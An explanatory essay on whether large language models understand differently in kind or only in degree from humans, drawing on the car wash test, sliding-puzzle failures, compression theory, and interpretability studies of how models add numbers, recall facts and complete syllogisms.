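# Whether AI systems understand in a different way from humans or only to a lesser degree

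## What a difference in kind would be

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large collections of text to produce text of their own. They write working software and solve hard mathematical problems, but they also make mistakes that users find bizarre. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about what this mixture shows. Some think the models understand less than people do, some think they understand in a different way, and some think they understand nothing.

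A small example is a question that spread across social media in February 2026. A user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. The user has to drive, since the car must be at the car wash, but all four chatbots in the original post recommended walking. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich then put the question to 53 models, and only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

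People get such questions wrong too, though less often. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 100 everyday choices that depend on an unstated requirement. Human raters picked the right action in 96.5% of their judgements, but this figure is slightly inflated because the same judgements decided which questions stayed in the test. The five strongest models did at least as well overall. Yet on one question, about a car that needs new tires fitted at a shop just across the street, the models correctly chose driving in only 46% of their answers on average.

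The error can be taken as a sign of less understanding. On this reading, the model partly understands that the car must come along, but the short distance influences its answer more, and a better model will make the error less often. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. They gave 12 models 1,145 questions of this type, selected because models fail them, and models with better general reasoning tended to avoid the error more often. The best model avoided it 54.8% of the time and the worst 8.8%.

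The error may instead point to a different understanding. Li and colleagues tested seven models, moving the car wash in small steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres away. A person who sees that the car has to be there says "drive" at every distance. In all seven models, the preference for walking faded smoothly as the distance grew, just as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need for the car only shifted the whole curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount. One model did answer correctly at short range, but its curve had the same shape as the others and started lower. Li and colleagues make no claim about the computation behind these answers, but the models behave as if the need for the car were one cue to weigh against others, whereas a person would treat it as decisive.

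Another reading is that the models understand nothing, and that the program links "short distance" with "walk" because the two often appear together in ordinary text. Wu and colleagues also went back to cases in which a model had noticed the problem and carried on regardless. When they removed the planning task and asked again, the model often stated the relevant piece of common sense. This might seem to refute the sceptical reading, but a sceptic can reply that reciting a fact is not understanding it. Someone who favours a difference in degree will say that the model had the knowledge but applied it unreliably, while someone who favours a difference in kind will say that no human keeps that fact so separate from the decision it governs. The error fits all of these accounts, partly because their proponents mean different things by "understanding".

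### Understanding, and what it is of

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, distinguish understanding from knowing isolated facts. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) start from the commonsense idea that to understand something is to see how it fits together. A student may know that an archduke died in Sarajevo in June 1914, that treaties bound the great powers to each other and that war broke out in August, but not know how the death led to the war. Since a person can see more or fewer of the connections, understanding comes in degrees.

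The philosopher James Woodward ties this grasp of connections to the ability to say what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who understands why the car must go to the car wash also sees that it can stay at home if the errand is to buy a gift card there. To test for this, Li and colleagues built their 100 choices in nearly identical pairs, with the requirement holding in only one version of each. When the requirement was absent, the ten models still acted as if it held in 12 to 39% of trials, against about 10% for the human raters. So some of the models' correct answers probably reflect a cautious habit of acting as if the requirement holds.

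Understanding a language is also different from understanding why something happens. A person can understand the English sentence "the moon causes the tides" without knowing why the moon does so, and a physicist who speaks no English can know why without understanding the sentence. The chatbots that recommended walking gave fluent, relevant replies, which is some evidence that they handle English. Their mistake was about washing, cars and places. A system could do well at one kind of understanding and badly at the other, so a claim that a model "understands" is hard to assess until one knows which kind is meant.

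### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic units. It cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer transforms the numbers and passes them on. The last layer gives a probability for every token that might come next. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…". A trained model gives "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one.

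The *weights* are the strengths of the connections between units. GPT-3, a model from 2020, had about 175 billion of them. At the start of training the weights are random, and so are the predictions. A separate program compares each prediction with the actual next word, calculates which weights contributed to the error, and adjusts them slightly to make that word more probable. After a very large number of adjustments, the weights stay fixed. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes while processing a given input, and they change with every word.

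Researchers who look inside these networks search the activations for *features*, which are patterns that respond to some property of the input. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature associated with refusing requests. The model refused much less when experimenters removed this feature and more when they added it. A *circuit* is a group of connected components that carries out an identifiable computation. Some models, for example, represent the days of the week in a circle and use it for sums that wrap around, such as finding the day three days after Saturday.

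Predicting text is only the first stage of training. Human workers then choose the best of several answers, and developers train the model on those choices. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to a rewarded result, such as a correct solution or a program that passes its tests. Describing a current chatbot as a next-word predictor therefore leaves out much of its training.

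### Degree and kind

Two systems differ in *degree* when one has less of what the other has, so a single scale can rank both. They differ in *kind* when they succeed and fail for different reasons, so no single ranking captures how they differ.

Scores on a range of tasks are the natural place to start looking. The numbers below are invented.

| Task (percentage correct) | Person | System A | System B |
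|---|---|---|---|
| Planning an errand | 95 | 80 | 60 |
| School arithmetic | 90 | 70 | 75 |
| Explaining why a machine broke down | 70 | 50 | 45 |
| Recalling case law | 40 | 30 | 90 |

The person beats System A on every task, and so comes out ahead however the tasks are weighted. It is natural to say that A has less of what the person has. System B beats the person at recalling case law but does worse on the other tasks overall, so their order depends on the weighting, and the scores don't show which weighting is right. If all four tasks count equally, the person averages about 74 and B about 68. If recalling case law counts for half of the total and the other tasks share the rest, B leads by 75 to about 63.

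If each of two minds does better than the other on some tasks, no single ranking fits the whole set, but this does not show that they succeed for different reasons or are different kinds of mind. A chess master beats a poet at chess and writes worse verse, yet nobody concludes that the two have different kinds of understanding. They have much the same capacities for learning and memory and have applied them to different things. Had they exchanged upbringings, they might well have exchanged strengths.

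Unevenness within a single skill is a stronger sign of a difference in kind. A chess master who can find a forced win in five moves can also find one in a single move, because the longer win contains the shorter. Mitchell writes in The Yale Review that people's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar tasks, but that this is not true of AI systems. Researchers call this unevenness "jagged intelligence", and some philosophers call it "strange intelligence".

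*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) gives a clear small-scale example. The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four grid of sliding tiles with one gap, and the player has to put the tiles in numerical order. Bhatia wrote out a million solutions as strings of tokens and trained a small language model to continue them. The model solved all but two of 3,000 new scrambled boards. Memorization cannot explain this, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements. Yet the model failed on a board one move from completion and on a board already in order, and it gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

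Every solution the model had completed passed through a board one move from finished, and the model made that last move correctly. It could not do so when it started from that board. Bhatia attributes this to the training data: randomly scrambled boards are almost never close to solved, and only about one in three million lies within 20 moves of the goal. Lack of practice would also fit the chess master and the poet. But a person who had practised only on badly scrambled boards would still recognise a finished one, because people play with the goal in mind. The model seems to have learned which move tends to follow which string, without separately grasping what the moves are for. That is a difference in why the model and a person succeed, and the near-perfect score on scrambled boards did not reveal it.

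The same can happen when one system scores higher than another throughout. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of past measurements. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time. On a certain test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. But LOOK-UP has no answer for a time missing from its table, while EQUATION works as well as before. LOOK-UP has what one may call associative knowledge, a store of links between particular cases. EQUATION has a compact explanatory model, though a very small one, in which many particular facts follow from a single principle.

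Which of the two understands falling objects better depends on what understanding is. On what Chen and colleagues call *model-based* accounts, it is having the right internal structure, so EQUATION clearly understands them better. On *ability-based* accounts, it is what a system can do, so the answer depends on how far the test goes beyond the table. On either account, one learns more from changing the conditions and seeing what fails than from adding up the score.

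### Four senses of "alien"

Writers who think that language models differ from people in kind often call them alien. The best-known version of the comparison comes from the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who wrote in *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test* (2022) that it was "as if a space alien suddenly appeared" and could talk with us in an eerily human way. Sejnowski asked what the nature of these systems' intelligence was if it was not human. "Alien" can mean at least four things, and not all of them bear on that question.

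A difference in kind can be a difference in **origin**. Human minds come from evolution and childhood, while language models come from the repeated adjustment of weights. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, draws on this contrast when he writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is "grown more than designed". Origin alone is weak evidence of a different kind of understanding, since two people can reach the same understanding of a theorem by very different routes. But it may help determine what a system's states are about. Chen and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that sorts a picture into "class 949". On some accounts, that label is about strawberries only because the training pictures showed strawberries, but this doesn't establish whether the classifier understands strawberries differently from humans.

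A system can also have an alien **pattern of abilities**, as System B does. Such a pattern is evidence about understanding, but the examples of the chess master and the poet show its limits.

**Mechanism** is the internal parts and steps by which a system gets from input to output. It bears directly on understanding if a model-based account is right, but on an ability-based account it matters only through its effects. Some differences in mechanism don't matter. For example, quartz and clockwork watches work differently, but both keep time.

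The last sense is **conceptual content**, the distinctions that a system draws. Russian speakers must choose between separate words for lighter and darker blue where English has one word, but an English speaker can learn the distinction in a minute. Pierucci and colleagues consider the stronger possibility that a model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. If understanding is a grasp of connections, a system that used such distinctions to connect things would clearly understand them differently. Whether any trained model does so is, as they say, an empirical question.

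Pierucci and colleagues also separate two other uses of "alien" that are easy to confuse with these. A system may have alien goals, which is a worry about what it will do and can arise regardless of how it understands the world. Or it may produce ideas that people were unlikely to reach but can follow once they see them, and the content of those ideas is not alien.

A system can differ from humans in one of these senses but not in another. Language models have a strange origin, but they learn from human writing, so their concepts could turn out to be quite ordinary. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes them as aliens that we built ourselves, and so as both alien and familiar. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recommends against using the phrase "alien intelligence" until someone makes it precise, because interpreting test scores requires assumptions that need support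 from evidence about mechanism. This warning applies to Sejnowski's comparison, which starts from how the models talk.

### The main positions

Researchers were about evenly split in 2022, when the debate took its present form. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey from that year in which 51% of 480 specialists in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could someday understand language in some non-trivial sense.

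Those who see a difference in degree hold that models already have some of what people have and will gain more of it as they grow. But the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued in 2022 that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that models may have a new mode of understanding, which works through statistical correlation on a vast scale. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that the difference could lie in concepts that people could not express. Defenders of a single concept of understanding reply that an unusual mechanism doesn't create a second kind of understanding, just as an unusual engine doesn't create a second kind of motion. Pluralists accept several senses of the word, a view that fits the framework of Chen and colleagues, so they can say that a model understands English grammar in one sense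 and fails to understand falling objects in another.

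## Understanding through vast association and through compact explanation

The proposal that language models have their own mode of understanding depends on the contrast between associative knowledge, like LOOK-UP's table, and a compact explanatory model, like EQUATION's formula. Mitchell and Krakauer, whose article came out online in 2022 and in *PNAS* in 2023, link the first to language models and the second to people.

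### From test scores to "modes of understanding"

Their argument starts with a weakness in tests. BERT, an early language model, came close to human scores on a task that presents an argument and asks which of two statements is consistent with it. In one example, the argument is that felons should be able to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The model must choose between the statement that car theft is a felony and the statement that it is not. Researchers found that the mere presence of words such as "not" helped predict the right choice. When they changed the data to remove these cues, BERT did little better than guessing.

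A person with BERT's original score would almost certainly have understood the arguments. Mitchell and Krakauer conclude that a test that works well for people may work badly for models, and that larger models can exploit correlations too subtle for people to notice. Perhaps every test contains enough of these correlations for a model to score almost perfectly without humanlike understanding. That possibility makes high scores inconclusive, but it doesn't show that the models lack such understanding.

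People understand through mental models of objects, situations and events, which include what causes what. Such understanding needs little data, uses few assumptions and makes causes clear. Mitchell and Krakauer give an example from astronomy. Ptolemy described the planets as moving on small circles whose centres moved along larger ones, Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses, and Newton explained the motion by gravity.

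They then ask three questions about language models:

1. Is it a mistake even to speak of understanding in a system that links words only to other words?
2. Do the models form something like human concepts despite having no physical experience, and do larger models form better ones?
3. If they don't, could correlations on an enormous scale do the same work as understanding, or even support reasoning that people cannot follow?

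AlphaZero, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seem to bring an "alien" intuition to their subjects. Mitchell and Krakauer tentatively suggest that such systems have new modes of understanding, and compare them to species adapted to different environments. In their view, large statistical models would suit problems that require huge stores of recorded knowledge, while human understanding would suit problems with little data and strong causal mechanisms. Mathematics fits this division poorly, because its proofs start from a few axioms, yet AI systems now solve hard mathematical problems.

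### Measuring how compact a model is

Information theory provides the measure of compactness that this contrast requires. Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that any regularity in data allows a shorter description of it. A one-line program can print 0001 repeated 2,500 times, but the shortest program that prints the results of 10,000 fair coin tosses is almost certain to be about as long as the list of results.

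The length of a description has two parts:

*L(M) + L(D|M)*

Here *M* is the model, *D* is the data and *L* is length in bits, where one bit records one yes-or-no choice. *L(M)* is the length of the model, and *L(D|M)* is the length of the extra information needed to recover the data exactly from the model. A model compresses the data if these two lengths add up to less than the length of the data written out in full.

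The table of all sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, each between 0 and 198. Specifying one of these 199 possible values takes log₂ 199, or about 7.64 bits, so listing every entry takes about 76,000 bits.

The carrying rule taught in schools produces the same table from about 2,000 bits, less than 3% of the table's size, and leaves no errors to correct. The sums of single digits take about 425 bits (100 entries with 19 possible values). The instructions for adding the columns and carrying the one take about 1,600 bits (some 200 characters of English at eight bits per character).

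| Way of recording the sums | Model (bits) | Data given the model (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every sum | 0 | 76,000 | 76,000 |
| Give common sums shorter codes | 600 | 74,000 | 75,000 |
| Add the columns but never carry from units to tens | 1,600 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Add the columns and carry | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

The figures are rounded. The second method works because the sum 99 appears 100 times in the table, while 0 and 198 appear once each. The third uses a slightly simpler rule, but 4,500 of its answers are too low by ten, and marking each entry as right or wrong takes 10,000 bits. For numbers up to 999, the table grows to a million entries and about 11 million bits, while a carrying rule worded for any number of columns stays the same length.

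Grünwald warns that a model's length depends on the language used to describe it. A difference as large as the one between 2,000 and 76,000 bits will remain under most reasonable changes of language, but a small difference may not. The 1,600 bits of instructions also work only for a reader who already knows English and can tell what a column is.

The same measure applies to the planets. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, describe how Kepler worked from Tycho Brahe's thick catalogue of observed positions. Kepler's laws let us work out each planet's path from a few numbers, such as the size of its orbit and how far the orbit departs from a circle. Kepler could not explain why the planets moved this way. Newton's laws did, and they also covered moons and comets. Chen and colleagues mention the view that Newton's model is deeper because Kepler's laws follow from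 it.

Newton's laws save little space compared with Kepler's when the data include only the positions of the planets. Their advantage appears when the data also include moons, comets and falling stones. How compact a model is therefore depends on how much of the world it has to cover, and a language model has to cover nearly everything people write about.

### Is understanding the same as compression?

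The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, turned this measure into a theory of understanding. One of its examples is a fellow student who memorized an entire logic proof to write it out quickly in an exam. If the student had forgotten even one trivial step, the rest would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers the main idea and the rules of the system, and rebuilds the proof from them.

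Under Wilkenfeld's definition, one person understands a thing better than another in a given context to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. A student and a logician can both produce the same proof, but the logician needs to store much less to do so.

Queloz and Beckmann object that a clever stenographer could rewrite Brahe's catalogue in shorthand and fit it into a much smaller book without understanding the heavens any better. The shorter codes for common sums similarly save some space but explain nothing about addition.

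Wilkenfeld's partial answer is that the theory concerns compression that a person could use. A computer might store a proof efficiently by recording patterns in its symbols, but it would be very surprising if a person could do so. Wilkenfeld considers it an advantage that the theory ties understanding to how humans process information. But this makes the theory of little help with the case at issue, a machine that can rebuild proofs from patterns no person could use.

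Queloz and Beckmann prefer to separate understanding from compression. In their view, understanding a domain means having a mental model of how its parts depend on one another. Such a model makes the domain more predictable, and one need not store what one can predict. Compression is then a result of understanding, though shorthand can produce a little of it by other means. This account applies more easily to machines because, under it, understanding depends on which structure a system has captured and not on whether a person could use that structure.

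*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), which Krakauer and Mitchell wrote with the neuroscientist John Krakauer, takes a stricter view than their earlier proposal. It distinguishes capability from intelligence. A calculator is highly capable at arithmetic, but it cannot draw an analogy between its functions or adapt a rule to a new purpose. A gifted mathematician may be poor at arithmetic and still explain more and more with a modest set of ideas. Physicists, for example, use the inverse-square law for gravity, electric charge, sound and light. The paper calls this doing "more with less", and calls relying on an ever-growing set of separate ideas "more with more". The three researchers expect language models to exceed people in many capabilities, as calculators do, but see no proof that the models are intelligent.

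This view is stricter than the one Mitchell and Krakauer took in their earlier article. There, they allowed that correlation at scale might be another mode of understanding, but now they count it as capability and reserve the term intelligence for compact explanation. Much depends on that definition. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition sets no limit on resources, so a system that achieves more by using more resources still counts as more intelligent. However, no definition can show whether language models actually work by accumulating separate facts.

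### Language models compress too

One reason to doubt it is that a program that predicts text well can also compress it. Suppose that a model gives the next word a probability *p*. A suitable code can then record that word in −log₂ *p* bits, which is one bit if the probability was a half and about ten if it was one in a thousand. The less the word surprises the model, the fewer bits it takes. A method called arithmetic coding does this for a whole text, and the length of the resulting file is close to

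*Σ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)*

which is the model's surprise at each token *xᵢ*, given the tokens before it, added up over the text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that the quality of the model's predictions determines almost entirely how well the method works. The same sum is what the first stage of training reduces, so training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text.

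In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, to compress data. It shrank a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, while the common program gzip shrank it to 32.3%. Although Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, it also compressed patches of images better than PNG, a format designed for images, and recorded speech better than FLAC, a format designed for sound.

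These figures leave out *L(M)*. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so the model and the compressed text together are about 140 times as long as the original. At the same rate of compression, the text would have to be about 150 gigabytes long before the total was shorter than the original, and nearly a terabyte before it was shorter than the output of LZMA2, the best of the standard programs on this text. Delétang and colleagues found, using smaller models, that for any given amount of text there is a model size beyond which extra weights add more to the total than they remove from the compressed text.

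Even a language model of 140 gigabytes may be much smaller than the terabytes of text it was trained on, so its size alone doesn't prove that it is closer to Brahe's catalogue than to Kepler's laws. Its size can also be measured differently. Anyone with the text and the training program can reproduce the weights, so one can count the short program instead of the weights, then add the bits needed to encode each piece of text using the model's predictions before it trains on that piece. Delétang and colleagues point out that this method favours large networks. Kepler's three short laws also leave out the geometry that a reader needs to use them. A fair comparison would have to count what a human reader already knows, and nobody knows how to do that.

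Models that compress text better also tend to perform better on benchmarks. Huang and colleagues tested 31 models on recent web pages, computer code and mathematical papers, and compared the results with scores on 12 benchmarks. In each area, the correlation between average score and bits per character, where fewer bits means better compression, was about −0.95. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, whom Queloz and Beckmann cite, argues that good prediction requires understanding, since predicting how a detective story ends, for example, requires following its particular facts, lies and motives. The correlation fits this argument, but it would also appear if better models had simply learned more of the small regularities that text and benchmarks share.

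By one measure, models compress more than people do. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and more than 40 models group everyday things such as birds and furniture. The models' groupings balanced simplicity against lost detail more efficiently, while people's categories kept distinctions that looked wasteful. The study covered how systems group words, not how they explain events, and it left out the leading commercial models. Still, it counts against any simple claim that only people compress.

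### Many local regularities or a few principles

Even if people and models both compress what they learn, they may do so differently. Perhaps people look for a few principles that apply everywhere, while models learn many regularities that each apply only in some cases.

Addition shows how this could work. A learner might notice that adding 10 raises the tens digit by one, that two numbers near 50 make about 100, and that a 7 and a 5 in the units column leave a 2. If 500 such observations, at 20 bits each, were enough to determine every entry in the table, the learner would get every sum right with 10,000 bits, a saving of more than 85%. But many of the observations would no longer apply to larger numbers, where the carrying rule still works. The model that solved scrambled sliding puzzles but failed one move from the goal looks more like this learner than like someone with a general rule.

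The usual training objective gives some reason to expect such a patchwork. It reduces only *L(D|M)*, the surprise that remains. Engineers choose the number of weights in advance, and using fewer of them does not directly improve the objective. The value of learning a regularity depends on how much surprise it removes in total, and therefore partly on how often it comes up. A law of physics that matters in one sentence out of a million may improve prediction less than a common habit of phrasing. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work in which models learn patterns of syntax first and then facts according to their frequency.

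But limited space favours principles. A model cannot store terabytes of text word for word in 140 gigabytes, and a rule that covers many cases takes up less room than the cases do. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) describes training as lossy compression, in which a model keeps some information from its data and discards the rest. The closer a model came to the best possible trade-off, the better it performed. Both pressures exist, but compression theory does not determine which is stronger for a given subject. Finding out requires evidence about the circuits inside trained models, or experiments such as those that train a model on orbits and check whether it has learned the law of gravity.

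Queloz and Beckmann say people value compact principles so highly partly because their memory is limited, and they need models they can store and work with in their heads. But limited memory only rules out very complicated models and doesn't explain the preference for a few elegant laws. Queloz and Beckmann trace that preference to social life. A doctor has to show patients in a short conversation that the diagnosis deserves their trust, and a teacher has to get a subject across in a limited number of lessons. Principles that can be stated briefly help with both.

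A system trained only to predict has no such need to explain itself. They argue that it will tend towards "opaque understanding", which predicts very well but is too complex for anyone to follow. If they are right, people and models may share a basic grasp of how the parts of a domain relate, in forms that different pressures have shaped. The difference would then be less deep than talk of separate modes suggests. Current chatbots are a less clear case, because developers also train them on human judgements of their answers. This training rewards clear explanations, although a clear explanation need not reflect the process that produced the answer.

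### Association in human experts

The comparison so far has been between models and people at their most systematic, but much human skill is less systematic. A radiologist may notice a tumour before being able to say what gave it away, and a chess master may see a good move at once and only then work out why it is good. Such skills come from long experience with particular cases, and the people who have them often cannot state the rules they follow. Queloz and Beckmann allow that a mental model can remain partly tacit, as a settled sensitivity to what matters and a readiness to draw the right conclusions.

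Even ordinary concepts may depend on stored cases. Shani and colleagues mention exemplar theory, the view that people classify a new thing by comparing it with remembered instances instead of applying a general description. Psychologists still disagree about how far this is true, but if it largely is, associative knowledge is a normal part of human understanding.

People can also hold the same knowledge in both forms. Wilkenfeld knows the multiplication table up to 12 by heart and also knows that multiplication is repeated addition. The memorized table makes algebra quicker, and the rule works for numbers beyond the table. The ability to use a principle when memory is not enough may distinguish human experts better than any lack of association does. A doctor who recognizes a disease at a glance can usually check that impression against how the disease affects the body, though someone with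 purely intuitive skill cannot.

Krakauer and colleagues describe an experiment in which monkeys and people learned two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols, with the correct pairing depending on which set was in force. After long trial and error, the brain activity of both developed a structure that let them infer which set applied. People who received a spoken explanation developed the same structure within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues take this to show the power of understanding, and add that nobody has yet demonstrated an equivalent in a language model. But the experiment also shows that slow association and a brief explanation can lead to the same internal structure. If that holds more widely, a model that learned from an enormous number of examples may have acquired more than associations.

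## How language models combine many partial mechanisms

Test scores cannot settle whether a model uses a general rule or thousands of local regularities, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the computations inside a network that lead to a given answer. Arithmetic suits this work because everyone agrees on the right answers and most people know the method schools teach.

### How one model adds 36 and 59

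At school, people learn to add 36 and 59 by carrying a 1 from the units to the tens. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, gets 95 without writing out any steps.

The network's individual units are hard to interpret because they tend to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million features that are easier to label, and traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others in producing the answer. Such a trace only suggests a mechanism, so they tested it by suppressing chosen features in the original model and checking whether the answer changed as expected from the trace.

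For 36 + 59, the trace contains several pathways that run at the same time. One estimates the rough size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. Another estimates the size more closely. A third finds the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activating a feature for a sum ending in 5. The answer, 95, fits both the rough size and the last digit, neither of which is enough to determine it alone.

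This method needs no carrying. In principle, the estimate of the sum only has to be within four of the correct answer, because any estimate from 91 to 99 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105, the nearest other numbers ending in 5. The last digit has to be exact, but finding it takes only the table of single-digit sums, which people also memorize.

When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36 + 59, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, but the last digit became that of 9 + 9. A rough estimate of 92 is closer to 88 than to 98, so the model's closer estimates of size must have mattered too. Suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. The pathways are therefore partly independent, as the trace suggested, but the simple account of them is incomplete.

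The feature for "6 plus 9" also works in text that does not look like arithmetic. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so adding 1959 to a volume number gives the year of publication. When the model completed a citation to volume 36, this feature was active and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The feature applies to every pair of numbers with those endings, so it can help with a citation where a memorized answer to "What is 36 + 59?" could not.

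This mechanism is still much less compact than the school rule. In a smaller model, the Anthropic researchers found 2,931 features that are prominent in two-digit addition. The mechanism is more like the imagined learner with 500 separate observations. Some of the mechanism's regularities are approximate and some are exact, and each covers many cases.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do sums through a separate process. Its account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of how it adds.

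### Adding on a circle

Researchers have a more complete account of a much smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer network to add modulo 113, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock and 0 follows 112. For example, 55 plus 71 is 126, which wraps around to 13. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and then answered almost all the others correctly, so memorization cannot explain its success.

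The finished algorithm treats numbers as angles:

1. A full turn stands for 113, so 55 becomes an angle of about 175° and 71 an angle of about 226°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the horizontal and vertical positions of a point on a circle.
2. The network combines the two rotations, using the rules cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*. The total is about 401°, which is the same position as 41°, the angle for 13. Sines and cosines repeat after every full turn, so wrapping around needs no extra step.
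3. The network compares this position with the position of every possible answer. The score for each answer is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match and lower for anything else.

On a single circle, however, the scores of neighbouring answers are almost the same, because the cosine changes very little near its peak. The network solves this by using five circles, on which the numbers go round 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as fast. Neighbouring numbers then lie far apart. Some distant numbers land close to the right answer on one circle, but not on all five. The total score for a candidate answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* is roughly

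*score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)*

where *k* takes each of the five speeds in turn. The table gives the scores for 55 + 71 if every circle counts equally.

| Candidate answer | One circle at the basic speed | Five circles added together |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 12 or 14 | 0.998 | −2.0 |
| 29 | 0.630 | 2.6 |
| 69 | −1.000 | 0.5 |

No wrong answer scores more than 2.6, so the correct one wins easily.

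Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by removing parts of the computation. The network did no better than chance without the five speeds, but it did slightly better than before when they removed all the others, about 95% of the possible speeds. The formula also accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

Writing out every answer would take about 87,000 bits, while the formula fits on one line. The network therefore has something close to a compact explanatory model, at least of this small subject. Beckmann and Queloz call this "principled understanding" in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), because one principle connects facts that the network could have stored separately.

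In *Position*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) discuss using language models to simulate people in social research. They warn of "alienness", in which a model matches human behaviour through mechanisms unlike those of humans, and give the circle algorithm as one example. The algorithm is partly familiar, since people add hours by moving the hand of a clock. No person would use five clocks at once, but the mathematics is ordinary, and anyone who remembers school trigonometry can follow it.

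*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found the same trigonometric rules in a network that does modular addition with images. One of the pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku does modular addition too, because it computes the last digit of a sum, which is the sum modulo 10. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which changes to the training settings led networks to learn different mechanisms for the same task.

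### Parallel routes to a fact

A model can also combine several routes to recall a single fact. Anthropic's researchers traced how a small 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", to which it gives a probability of 65%. The words "plays" and "sport" activate features that raise the scores of sports in general, including football. The name activates features that raise the score of basketball and lower that of football. Suppressing either set of features had a large effect on the answer but a much smaller one on the other set, which suggests that the routes are separate.

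A language model sometimes uses a shortcut alongside a longer chain of reasoning. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found a two-step route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, along with a direct link from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step does affect the answer. The answer "Austin" alone would not have shown this, since the direct link also leads to it.

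In this example, both routes favour the same city. A mixture of routes matters more when they favour different answers.

### Logic and plausibility

Logic provides such cases because a valid argument can have an absurd conclusion. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) looked for the circuit that GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, uses to complete arguments of the form "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The correct continuation is C.

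The early layers favour B, because B followed the words "All A are" in the first premise. Other components detect that B has appeared twice, and one of them lowers B's score. Later components carry information about the remaining letters to the end of the sentence, where C now scores highest. The model did worse when the researchers disabled this circuit, but it still succeeded when they kept the circuit and disabled the other components of the same type.

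The circuit works with any letters, so it doesn't depend on remembered arguments. It also works for other valid forms of argument on which the model is at least 60% accurate. But it finds the conclusion by eliminating a repeated term, whereas a person who understands the argument sees that everything in the first group must be in the third. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model has a reasoning mechanism that transfers to new cases, but no abstract building blocks of logic.

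The researchers then used ordinary words. For example, "All pilots are people" and "All people are blond" together imply that all pilots are blond, which is false. To handle such arguments, the model still needed the logical circuit, but components that encode general knowledge also influenced the answer. Beckmann and Queloz describe the circuit as drowned out by mechanisms that respond to content, but the researchers themselves claim only partial contamination.

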